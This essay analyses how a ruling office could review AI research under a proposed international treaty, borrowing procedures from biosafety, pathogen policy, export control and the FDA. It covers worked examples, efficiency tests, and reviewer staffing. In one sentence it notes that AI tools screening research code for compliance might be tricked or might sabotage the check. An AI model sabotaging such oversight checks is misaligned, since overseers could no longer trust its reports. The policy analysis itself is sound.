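A project that involves several institutions can face the same biosafety review at each one. *Innovation in biosafety oversight* (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020) reports that this duplication adds cost and delay without evidence that it improves safety. It describes an agreement, organised through Harvard's medical research network, that lets one committee decide for all the institutions involved. A similar agreement for AI research would prevent boards from giving conflicting decisions on a joint project, but the partners could choose the most lenient board.

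The consistency and correctness of committees' decisions are harder to establish than how long they take. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* drew on a 2024 survey answered by 541 biosafety staff, about half of those invited. The survey included questions on perceived effectiveness, but staff ratings of their own system cannot show whether two committees would put the same experiment in the same category. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving identical applications to several committees, or by having outsiders re-examine past decisions, as Defense analysts did with 103 of Commerce's export classifications.

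### Public minutes and new rules

Outsiders now have more material for checking a biosafety committee's work. Institutions used to provide minutes only on request. NIH now expects them to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025, according to the notice quoted on Florida Atlantic University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page. Rosters must also list each member's name and role, according to Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page.

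Institutions still decide what to redact from their minutes. The committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) understood the rule to allow redacting project titles only to protect trade or patent secrets, or for campus or national security. Virginia Tech sends its minutes to the university's lawyers before posting them. Minutes also tend to be brief. Michigan State's show how the committee classified the streptococcus project and what it asked, but a researcher elsewhere would struggle to predict from them how a slightly different project would fare.

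In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, and it took comments until 19 October. The draft would extend the committees' remit beyond engineered genetic material to other biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions, but would drop genetically modified plants (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). It would also let one or a few members approve lower-risk work for the whole committee, which the current rules forbid, according to a comparison by NIH (2026).

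The draft would remove the category of experiments that require only notice. A biologist making a low-risk modified mouse would have to wait for approval, though one committee member could give it. Approvals would last at most three years, after which the researcher would have to reapply from the beginning. The conflict rule would cover "any other conflict of interest" as well as financial ones. Institutions would have to post their incident reports online.

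ABSA International (2026), the biosafety professionals' association, had asked NIH in March to clarify which matters it would treat as compliance and which it would leave to local oversight. The draft would let committees lower containment for risk group 2 organisms without asking NIH, but it would require institutions to get NIH approval for a written assurance of compliance at least every four years.

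### The federal panel on enhanced pathogens

After a dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012, the US government created separate reviews for experiments that might be too dangerous to do at all. From 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services reviewed projects expected to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that researchers have made more transmissible or more virulent.

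By 2021 the panel had reviewed only three projects. It reviewed a project only if the funding agency referred it. Critics called the process opaque because the department did not disclose the panel's members or publish its reasoning. Without published decisions, nobody outside the government could tell whether very few projects met the definition or NIH was referring too few of them.

The rules then changed twice in just over a year. In May 2025 an executive order called for a new policy on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful. In June NIH announced that it would end support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for other dangerous gain-of-function research. It also told grant recipients to review their ongoing work, according to a notice from the University of Maine.

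In July 2026 the White House released the permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced the 2017 guidance and the dual-use research policies of 2012, 2014 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it defeat a vaccine. The prohibition applies only if the research could also cause significant harm to society.

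### A category for borderline research

The July policy has a separate category for research that "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes. The government may fund this research, but only after a review to make sure that it does not fall under the ban. Borderline projects therefore have their own procedure, with several steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project meets either definition and confirms the answer in writing.
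2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, carry out an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming prohibited research.
4. A single federal review body examines these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. Expedited reviews, for emergencies and national security, should take no more than 30.
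5. The funding agency decides.

If work that received a favourable recommendation later looks as though it may meet the definition of prohibited research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can make both the researcher and the institution ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

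Under the policy, researchers who say that their work falls in neither category normally avoid the federal review, but the review body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of these claims each year. Unlike the old panel, the review body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations.

Deciding which category a project belongs to may be difficult. Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and not if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely. A project is prohibited when the risk is "substantial". Reviewers must therefore place a forecast on a scale with at least three levels, none of which the policy defines with a number. Two virologists could agree that an experiment had a 10 per cent chance of producing a more transmissible virus and still disagree about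 whether the government may fund it.

*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the earlier frameworks focused on a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new one focuses on the possible consequences of the research. There is a good reason for the change, because a list can miss dangerous work on an unlisted organism, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate the rules instead of clarifying them, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

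The transition has been slow for researchers whose projects NIH had already flagged. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that their work would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and the review body existed, steps due in October and November 2026. Some researchers had already been waiting for more than a year when the policy came out.

### Germany's committees for all disciplines

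German research institutions have committees that review a much wider range of research. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, asked institutions to set up ethics committees for security-relevant research, which means work in any discipline whose results others could misuse to cause serious harm. A joint committee of the two organisations supports the local ones.

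The recommendations included examples from computing and engineering, such as speech recognition research that could also be used for abusive surveillance of communications. An AI researcher at a German university can therefore take a worry about misuse to an existing committee without first showing that the project fits a biological category.

Biosafety committees generally advise researchers and do not license their work. They can discuss a risk early and suggest changes, but their opinion would not protect a researcher from prosecution under a criminal ban. An office applying such a ban would have to decide whether a project was legal, whereas a committee can recommend caution without deciding exactly where the legal line falls.

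### Would review boards work for AI?

Categories like NIH's could spare most AI researchers from asking for a ruling. Work on small models for a named application might be exempt, while larger experiments might need notice or approval. The hospital group could test its new optimizer on small tumour-detection models after filing a short form, and would need approval only to try it on a general-purpose language model. The rules would also need to define when a project starts, perhaps at the first training run.

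The inputs to an AI experiment may indicate less about its danger than a bacterium's species does about the danger of a biology experiment. If Barnett is right that many algorithmic advances need little hardware, exempting small experiments could let through many of the ideas that a ban is meant to stop. Reviewers could instead sort projects by their expected consequences, as the 2026 pathogen policy does and as MIRI's narrower text would. In principle, that catches more of the dangerous work, but it requires forecasts that reviewers find hard to make.

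Containment is also less useful for AI. A biosafety committee can approve most experiments by requiring a suitable laboratory. A review board could attach similar conditions to Controlled Research, such as using monitored computers or delaying publication. Such conditions could not make Banned Research acceptable, because the treaty is meant to prevent the discovery itself.

Local boards would still have advantages. Their members would know the researchers and the equipment, and could ask questions while a project was easy to change. A doctoral student might also talk more freely to a board at their own university than to an agency that could prosecute. But the boards' decisions would probably be inconsistent. If boards at the same university can differ by a factor of two in how long they take, hundreds of boards interpreting "materially advance" on their own are unlikely to agree.

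Each board would also judge projects that bring its institution money and prestige. Outside members and conflict rules reduce this conflict of interest but do not remove it. The threat of losing grants across the institution gives boards a reason to be strict, and it may matter more to a large university than any single project. That threat would be much weaker for AI, because companies that fund their own research have no such grants to lose. The pathogen policy also has limited reach outside federal funding. It only encourages institutions without such funding to follow its procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take new legislation.

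The arrangement for drug-resistance experiments suggests a way to divide the work between local boards and a ruling office. The boards could sort applications, help researchers prepare them, and send the doubtful ones to the office, whose answers would bind prosecutors. The office would also have to accept requests directly, since an independent programmer or a three-person company has no board.

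## What an AI research request would contain and how it would be decided

MIRI's draft contains little about how a ruling office would work, so a designer would have to borrow most of the procedure from export control and biosafety. The forms, answers and time limits below are proposals adapted from those fields, except where a source is named.

Suppose a university group in a country that has joined the agreement wants to train a transformer to find tumours in medical images. The network splits each scan into 4,096 patches. Like other transformers, it relies on attention, which compares each patch with all the others. One pass over a scan takes 4,096 × 4,096 comparisons, or about 17 million. The group's method compares each patch with only the 256 patches most likely to matter for it, which cuts the comparisons to a sixteenth. Testing the method would take 3 × 10^20 FLOP in total.

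The group's training run would use 3 per cent of the computation at which the draft requires approval. Eight H100 chips at full speed could finish it in about ten and a half hours. The group needs no licence, but Article VIII restricts research regardless of the size of the run, and its exemption for medical diagnosis may not cover a method that would also work on text.

### What the applicant would state

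| Item | The imaging group's entry |
|---|---|
| Question and proposed answer | Is this Restricted Research? No, because medical diagnosis is exempt |
| Method | Attention limited to 256 selected patches, with the code that selects them |
| Model type and size | Image transformers with 20 to 300 million parameters |
| Computing | 3 × 10^20 FLOP, including tuning and failed runs |
| Data | 400,000 anonymised scans and no text |
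| Expected results | Equal accuracy for about half the computing |
| Known wider uses | Might work on any long input, including text; the group has not tried |
| Publication plan | Paper and code in ten months |
| Material changes | Training on text, using over 25 per cent more computing, releasing code early, or finding a gain above threefold |

The entry on wider uses would matter most in a borderline case. Applicants would rather leave it blank, but they usually know better than any official where else their method might work. If they have to list those uses, the office can later tell whether they failed to foresee a use or concealed it.

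The entry for computing power needs a fixed way of counting operations. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw total and its equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, so an applicant could not lower the figure by using less precise arithmetic. Their definition of a training run also includes large searches for good settings.

Deciding how much code to demand is harder. For runs that need approval, the draft requires all the training code and data, which seems excessive for a ten-hour experiment. The office could ask only for the new component. Scher suggests that AI tools could screen research code and report only what bears on compliance, without showing proprietary details to human inspectors, but warns that someone might trick the tools or the tools might sabotage the check. Scher also mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of an organisation's code. An applicant could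 use such a ledger as evidence of what the project looked like on the day of the request.

The list of material changes would limit the number of amendments the office has to review. Under the draft, the technical body approves a set of small modifications to monitored training runs in advance, and the operator reports only the ones it makes. The imaging group could likewise get its routine adjustments cleared at the start.

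### The possible answers

| Answer | What the applicant may do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Not restricted | Start work without monitoring | Two years, or until a material change |
| Allowed on conditions | Start work, which stays outside Restricted Research while the conditions hold | The same, but it ends if the applicant breaks a condition |
| Controlled | Start work under monitoring and open the results to the office | Until the project ends, with a yearly check |
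| Banned | Nothing, unless the applicant redesigns the project | Until the boundary moves or new evidence appears |
| Too vague to rule on | Resubmit with the facts the office lists as missing | No legal effect |

The two-year term is a guess. It is shorter than the three years NIH's draft biosafety policy would allow for approvals, because AI methods change faster than containment rules do.

A favourable answer would have to bind the office itself, the domestic agency that imposes penalties, and the prosecutors. Otherwise the group could end up like the exporter of explosive detectors, whose official letter was ignored by another department. Scher and colleagues give the case of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Under their draft, each of the three states must prevent any Banned Research on its territory, so a ruling from one national office would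 only partly protect the project. An international ruling has a different weakness, because the draft lets either the United States or China veto the technical body's decisions, with no time limit. The agreement would need a short veto period, after which a ruling became final.

Only the applicant would get this protection; other researchers could cite the ruling but not shelter behind it.

Some rulings will prove wrong even when the applicant told the truth. The form asks for both facts, such as the data and the model size, and forecasts, such as the expected gain. A false statement of fact should void the ruling, but a mistaken forecast that the applicant honestly believed should not, since the office had the same chance to doubt it. The office could still withdraw the ruling for future work, and an applicant who stopped on notice would face no penalty for earlier work. That protects applicants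 from prison but gives them no right to finish or publish the project. The state could also compensate them for wasted work, though the office would probably refuse more requests if it had to pay for mistaken approvals.

### Tests the office could apply

The applicant's stated purpose is the easiest test to apply, but also the weakest. Article VIII exempts work on specific applications, so every applicant has a reason to name one. The office can still use the stated purpose to identify applicants who admit to a forbidden aim, and can hold applicants to it later.

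Reviewers would test breadth by checking whether the method depends on anything specific to the application. For example, a technique that relies on the symmetry of the human skull will not help a chatbot. The group's attention method, by contrast, uses nothing specific to tumours, or even to images.

Muon, an optimizer, shows how a method can cross over from image classifiers to large language models. It cut the record for training a small image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, according to PyPI's *Muon opimizer*, and the Kimi laboratory has used it to train large language models. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites a finding that, at larger scale, Muon uses computing twice as efficiently as AdamW, the usual optimizer. But *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two on small models by training time and found Muon ahead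 on images and AdamW ahead on language. An official who had seen only the image results could reasonably have predicted either that Muon would improve language model training or that it would not.

The third test is the measured gain in training efficiency:

G = C_old / C_new

Here C_old is the computing the existing method needs to reach a given level of performance, and C_new is what the new method needs to reach the same level. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much computing.

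For the imaging group, the office could estimate the gain before any training. If attention takes up a share s of all the computing, and the new method does a sixteenth of that part, then

G = 1 / (1 − s + s/16)

Attention takes about half the computing on scans of this size, which gives a gain of 1.9. It might take only a tenth in a language model that reads short passages, for a gain of 1.1, or four-fifths in one that reads very long documents, for a gain of 4. All three figures assume that the network learns just as well when it skips most comparisons, which only an experiment can show.

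The office could set a numerical threshold for "dramatically" in Article VIII. A threshold of 3 would match an average year of algorithmic progress, by the estimate MIRI uses. Applicants would then know whether their work exceeded the threshold, but they might split one large improvement into several small ones to stay below it. The total gain is also hard to calculate from the parts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a total gain of 7.9 from several improvements combined, whereas multiplying the individual gains had predicted 21.7.

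The choice of C_old matters as much as the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network at a time. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because the gain stays at 2. An office would therefore have to publish its reference methods and keep them current.

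The office would also have to check how applicants tune their experiments. Researchers are ordinarily tempted to compare a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested ten optimizers and found that many of the claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times shrank against a well-tuned AdamW. An applicant hoping for a favourable ruling would be tempted to do the opposite and tune the new method badly so that its gain looked small. The office could require applicants to put equal effort into tuning both methods.

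### Why a small pilot can mislead

It would be convenient if small experiments were harmless and a small pilot could show which methods mattered. The evidence is against both.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of recent innovations. He catalogued 36 innovations and, for each, added up the computing used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware. The hardware estimate rests on the 23 innovations for which he could establish a figure, 13 of which needed no more than eight H100s. A cap on total operations at the level used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would also have allowed about half of the 36.

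In his table, 15 of the 36 took less than the imaging group's 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of these needed almost none, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. The paper that introduced the transformer used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a seventh of the imaging group's total, so an exemption for experiments the size of the group's would also have covered the transformer.

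Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work that confirmed the methods at scale, so discovery took more computing than they show. Among innovations that needed more than negligible computing, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. But Barnett expects that researchers under a cap would use less computing and look for methods that suit small machines.

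Gundlach and colleagues studied how efficiency gains change with scale by training transformers and LSTMs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformers to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the gain from switching to transformers was about 350-fold. Most of the other improvements they tested, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each gave less than a twofold gain and seemed to help about equally at every size.

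The growth follows from the fitted curves. Loss measures a model's prediction error, and some of it remains however long training lasts. The removable part falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the computing used. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of computing gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Every hundredfold increase in computing multiplies the gain by about 3.6. A method whose gain grew at this rate from only 1.1 in a pilot of 3 × 10^20 FLOP would reach a gain of about 14 at the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

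Few methods behave like the transformer, and the extrapolation is sensitive to its inputs. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain from all the innovations they counted between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360, but changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can lower that total to 485 or raise it to 35,860. They also say some methods might do worse than the old ones in small tests and overtake them only later.

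Pilots can also overstate how much a method would help at scale. Ma found that the speedup from the best optimizers, including Muon, fell from 1.4 times in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 times in models with 1.2 billion. An office that relied on results from the smaller models would have restricted a method that offers little benefit in larger ones.

Better pilots would help somewhat. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that models with as few as 4 million parameters follow regular scaling laws, but only after heavy tuning. They saw no pattern when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Training a 4-million-parameter language model on 80 million words or word fragments takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, so 256 such runs would use less than 0.2 per cent of the imaging group's budget. However, Lourie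 and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate to large models.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on past results is that they may understate how useful new methods would be at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they kept scaling up. With a long-term cap on computing, which a ruling office would work under, researchers might find methods that make much better use of small runs.

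A sensible request would therefore report the gain for equally tuned models of at least three sizes. A gain that rises with model size would be a reason for caution, even if every figure fell below the threshold. A flat gain would be reassuring but not conclusive.

### Ruling on the imaging project

The case for "not restricted" is respectable. The application is on Article VIII's list, the data contain no text, and the expected gain of 1.9 is below a threshold of 3. The results for Muon on small models also show that success with images does not necessarily carry over to language.

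Someone arguing for "Controlled" would first point to how broadly the research could apply, since attention is central to language models. Several entries in Barnett's catalogue are more efficient ways of performing it. FlashAttention, which reorganises how chips handle the operation, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about twice the group's budget. An earlier memory-saving version of attention took 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Useful work on attention is clearly possible at this scale, and monitoring would let the office see a surprising result early.

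The argument for "Banned" relies on the estimated fourfold gain on long documents, which would probably count as dramatic, and on the fact that nobody can withdraw code once it is published. But the estimate assumes that the method works on text, which the group has not tested. A rule that banned every method with a conceivable use in language models would also stop a lot of medical imaging research. "Too vague to rule on" would be right only if the group had withheld the selection code or refused to describe its data.

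The best answer is probably to allow the project on conditions. The office could require the group to:

- train only on scans, within the stated computing budget
- report the gain at three model sizes before the largest run
- keep the selection code on university machines
- submit the paper and code 60 days before publication

These conditions burden the group little except for the last, which delays credit for the work and could make the group miss a conference deadline. It also matters most, because publication makes the method available to everyone, not just the few people involved in the experiment.

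The direct way for the office to find out whether the method helps language models is to have someone train one, but the ban may prohibit that research. If the group ran the test, it might make the discovery that the ruling was meant to avoid. Government staff could run it in a secure facility, but then the state would hold the result, and other members of the agreement might reasonably worry about how the state would use it. For a project with an expected gain of 1.9, relying on the arithmetic and the publication check seems better than ordering the test, although reviewers will sometimes guess wrong.

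### If the method speeds up language models fourfold

Suppose six months later the office clears an amendment letting the network read patients' written records alongside their scans. The records are long, and the method reaches the usual performance on them with a quarter of the computing. The group did nothing wrong, but it now has a method that could make a 10^24 FLOP training run perform like one of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 used. Algorithmic efficiency usually triples each year, so a fourfold gain is about 15 months of progress.

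Article IX of the draft requires each domestic agency to set up "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same clause. Scher and colleagues point to the US Energy Department's incident reporting system and government instructions for handling leaks of classified information as possible models.

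The article sets no deadline for reporting and offers no immunity, and it directs the same agency to punish Restricted Research. A researcher who reported the discovery might therefore be supplying evidence for a prosecution. The ruling would have to promise that anyone who followed its conditions, stopped and reported promptly would face no penalty. It could reasonably copy the 24-hour deadline in the American pathogen policy.

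After the report, the office would withdraw permission to use the method on text and have the agency secure the code and results. It might let the work on scans continue as Controlled Research, since the tumour detector is still as useful as before. Article IV lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, but only from the limits on training runs, so the article would need new wording to allow an exception for a research method.

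The draft would also make the method hard to use lawfully in large training runs, because runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher also proposes that inspectors check the code of monitored runs for new methods. Neither measure would cover a small cluster outside the monitored facilities, where a 10^22 FLOP run using the method could achieve what previously took four times as much compute.

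Containment would work only if the group had not yet published. Under the 60-day condition, only the office and the group would have the paper, but without that condition the code might already have spread after the first good results on scans. In either case, the students who wrote the code would still remember how it worked. Even with immunity from prosecution, members of a group that reported honestly might be subject to Article IX's employment monitoring for years.

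## How fast rulings could come

Export officials and biosafety committees take weeks or months to answer a request, while many AI experiments take hours. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, described leaving an AI agent to adjust the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Two months later, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reported that two agents looking for better optimizers had completed about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. At that rate they would complete more than 80,000 runs in 118 days, the median time the State Department took to make a jurisdiction determination in GAO's audit.

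Thousands of runs can produce very little progress. Prime Intellect's best agent reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2 per cent fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. Agents have also struggled with less well-defined work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so agents may already do better.

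METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the central estimate is right, such a company now loses as much progress in a four-month wait as it used to lose in an eight-month wait.

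No office could rule on every experiment, so a ruling would have to cover a whole project and let the experiments vary within it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a project that would suit this approach. An AI agent was the only researcher on an image-recognition network for ten weeks. It tried about 100 design changes, and its median run took two and a half hours. Nobody could have listed the changes in advance, because the agent chose each one after seeing earlier results. The human team intervened only about nine times, for example to allow a larger network or move to a harder dataset, and an office would want to hear about perhaps four of these. Before each run, the agent also recorded its reasons, the planned change and the computing budget. A similar log could serve as a report to the office.

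### How many reviewers

The volume of scientific papers gives a rough idea of how many requests an office might receive. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, received 42,152 submissions across all fields in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Suppose 1 per cent of them came from projects that led to a request, and each request took 20 hours of staff time:

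42,152 × 0.01 × 20 ≈ 8,400 hours a month

A reviewer who works 130 hours a month and spends 80 per cent of them on requests supplies 104 hours, so the office would need about 81 reviewers. Both the 1 per cent and the 20 hours are guesses, and the number of reviewers is very sensitive to them.

| Share of papers leading to a request | Hours per request | Requests a month | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
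| 0.1% | 20 | 42 | 8 |
| 1% | 5 | 422 | 20 |
| 1% | 20 | 422 | 81 |
| 1% | 60 | 422 | 243 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,108 | 405 |

The middle case comes to about 5,000 requests a year, compared with the 300 commodity jurisdiction requests the State Department now expects. This estimate may be too high, since most arXiv papers have nothing to do with frontier AI and a ban would drive many people out of the field. It could be too low, because companies keep much of their research unpublished and many projects never lead to a paper.

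The number of requests would probably grow. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv's monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI tools make papers quicker to produce. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

### Why waits grow near full capacity

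The simplest formula for a queue gives the average time T from filing a request to receiving an answer:

T = S / (1 − ρ)

S is the average time a request takes to handle, and ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's available time that requests take up. T is five times S at 80 per cent load and twenty times S at 95 per cent. A request that needs 20 hours of work would therefore take 100 working hours (roughly three weeks) at the lower load and 400 (roughly three months) at the higher one.

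Waits grow so fast because requests arrive irregularly. After a busy week, a reviewer at 80 per cent load can use the spare fifth of their time to catch up. A reviewer at 95 per cent has only a twentieth of their time to clear the same backlog, and another busy week may come before they finish.

The formula assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying handling times. Waits are much shorter when reviewers share a queue. With the same assumptions about arrivals and handling times, five reviewers sharing one queue would answer in about 31 working hours on average at 80 per cent load and 90 hours at 95 per cent. If all 81 reviewers could handle any request, there would be almost no queue at 80 per cent load. But an expert on chip fabrication may not be able to review work on optimizers, so a real office would probably have several small teams, and its waits would be longer.

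Sharing a queue cannot help once requests exceed what the whole staff can handle. If requests doubled every two years, as arXiv's submissions have, an office that started at 80 per cent of capacity and hired nobody would reach full capacity in under eight months, and its backlog would keep growing after that.

### What should happen when the office misses a deadline

A default rule determines what happens to a request when the deadline passes without an answer. The three main options have different weaknesses when the office falls behind or someone deliberately floods it with requests.

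| Default rule | In a backlog | Under deliberate flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means permission | Lawful work goes ahead, but so does any dangerous project the office has not reached | A dangerous request can hide among sham ones until the deadline passes |
| Silence means refusal | Lawful work stops, and the office has little reason to hurry | A rival company or state can hold up everyone's research |
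| Provisional permission with reporting | Work starts within fixed limits, and the office can stop it later | Sham applicants gain little, but reports may pile up unread |

Flooding the office with sham requests would take little effort because language models can write plausible ones. Reviewing 1,000 of them for the full 20 hours each would occupy all 81 reviewers for about two months.

A company that doesn't know whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will regulate its product as a drug, a medical device or a biological product can settle the matter by filing a request for designation. The answer determines which of the agency's centres reviews the product. According to FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025), the request may run to 15 pages and must include the company's own recommendation. If the FDA doesn't reply within 60 days of the filing date, the centre the company recommended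 becomes the designated one, under the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The FDA's designation is binding, and the agency can change it only under conditions in the statute and regulations, according to RAPS's *International Combination Products*.

The FDA met this deadline for all eight designations it made in fiscal 2023. The same office gives informal, non-binding assessments, which require the same analysis and have a 60-day target but no penalty for lateness. FDA Law Blog's figures imply that only about 25 of 59 assessments that year met the target. The blog concludes that the agency acts promptly when deadlines are mandatory and missing them has consequences.

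That conclusion leaves out the time before filing. The 60 days start when the FDA files a request, which it does only if it judges the request complete. In fiscal 2023 it received 66 requests and found that 54 had too little information to file. The year before, it turned away 35 of 41. A deadline gives officials a reason to be strict about completeness, though these figures don't show that they reject requests to protect their record. FDA Law Blog blames the 15-page limit, which makes it hard to fit in everything the agency wants. Applicants may also be at fault. Eastern Research Group, which assessed the informal process for the FDA, found that some companies were reluctant to supply information that might not support the answer they wanted. The time from receipt to acceptance ranged from 0 to 287 days, with a median of 9, though two outliers accounted for most of the range.

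The deadlines also did not cover appeals. BioWorld reported that a law firm claimed in a petition that at least one appeal against a designation had been pending for 18 months. The firm asked the FDA to decide appeals within 60 days.

A ruling office could avoid some of these problems by starting the clock when it receives a request, pausing it only once for missing facts, and setting a deadline for appeals. But it should not copy the FDA's default for every project. When the FDA misses its deadline, the company gets the review centre it prefers, and the product still has to meet that centre's requirements. If an AI project went ahead because the office was late, there might be no further check before the researchers made a dangerous discovery.

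Provisional permission would suit most borderline projects better. After 30 days without an answer, applicants could start work within their stated computing budget, as long as they kept a log, published nothing and stopped if the office told them to. They would face no penalty for work done before being told to stop. The imaging group from the earlier example could begin testing its attention method on scans after a month, and the office could still block publication.

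This default is still risky if the discovery itself is dangerous, because an order to stop may come too late. For a short, published list of subjects, such as training methods designed to evade the FLOP limits, a request should count as refused if the office doesn't answer in time. Any backlog would then hold up these applicants, so the office should review their requests first.

### Ways to shorten the queue

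Published exemptions for clearly harmless work would reduce the number of requests the office receives, as would local review boards that answer easy questions and send on the rest. Suppose staff spend an hour sorting each of the 422 monthly requests and can settle 60 per cent of them at that stage, while the others still take 20 hours each. The monthly workload falls from 8,400 hours to about 3,800, and the office needs about 36 reviewers instead of 81.

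Easy requests also need their own track. If a reviewer has one 40-hour case and eight one-hour cases and takes the long case first, the nine applicants wait an average of 44 hours. Taking the short cases first cuts the average to just over 9 hours and delays the long case by only 8 hours. A steady supply of easy requests could postpone hard ones indefinitely, so the office would have to reserve some reviewers for the hard cases.

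Limits on how many requests each applicant can file are easy to evade. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Submissions still reached a record that month, although they might have risen further without the limit. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as noted on the astronomy blog telescoper (2026). A ruling office could instead count requests by project and institution, and require a named person to take responsibility for each request.

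Fees would make flooding more expensive. The FDA charges nothing for a request for designation but $7,820 for a separate, non-binding opinion on how it would classify a device, according to MedDeviceGuide. At that price, 1,000 sham requests would cost nearly $8 million. A large company or a government could still afford that, but even a single fee would be too much for a doctoral student with one question. It would be fairer for the office to charge a deposit, return it for any complete, genuine request, and waive it for applicants who cannot pay.

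### How accurately AI can classify requests

Scher suggests automated checks that would pass a case to human reviewers only when necessary. Customs classification offers some evidence of how well this might work, because officials have published thousands of rulings on which tariff code covers a product. The first six digits of a code are the same worldwide, and the United States adds four more.

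*ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) collected 18,731 US customs rulings and held back 200 for a test. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) used 632 online marketplace products that human experts had classified. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system on the same products.

| Test | System | Six digits correct | All ten correct |
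|---|---|---|---|
| 200 customs rulings | GPT-5 | 55.5% | 25% |
| 200 customs rulings | Llama 3.3, trained on past rulings | 57.5% | 40% |
| 632 marketplace products | Best agent of 2025, using GPT-5 | 62.4% | 46.8% |
| 632 marketplace products | Fixed workflow using Qwen3.6-plus, 2026 | 64.2% | Not tested |

Yang and colleagues report that experienced human classifiers get about 95 per cent of ten-digit codes right. The AI systems in these tests are older than today's best models, so an office could probably do better now. Cost would not be an obstacle, since Yuvraj and Devarakonda estimated that GPT-5 could classify 1,000 products for about $3.30.

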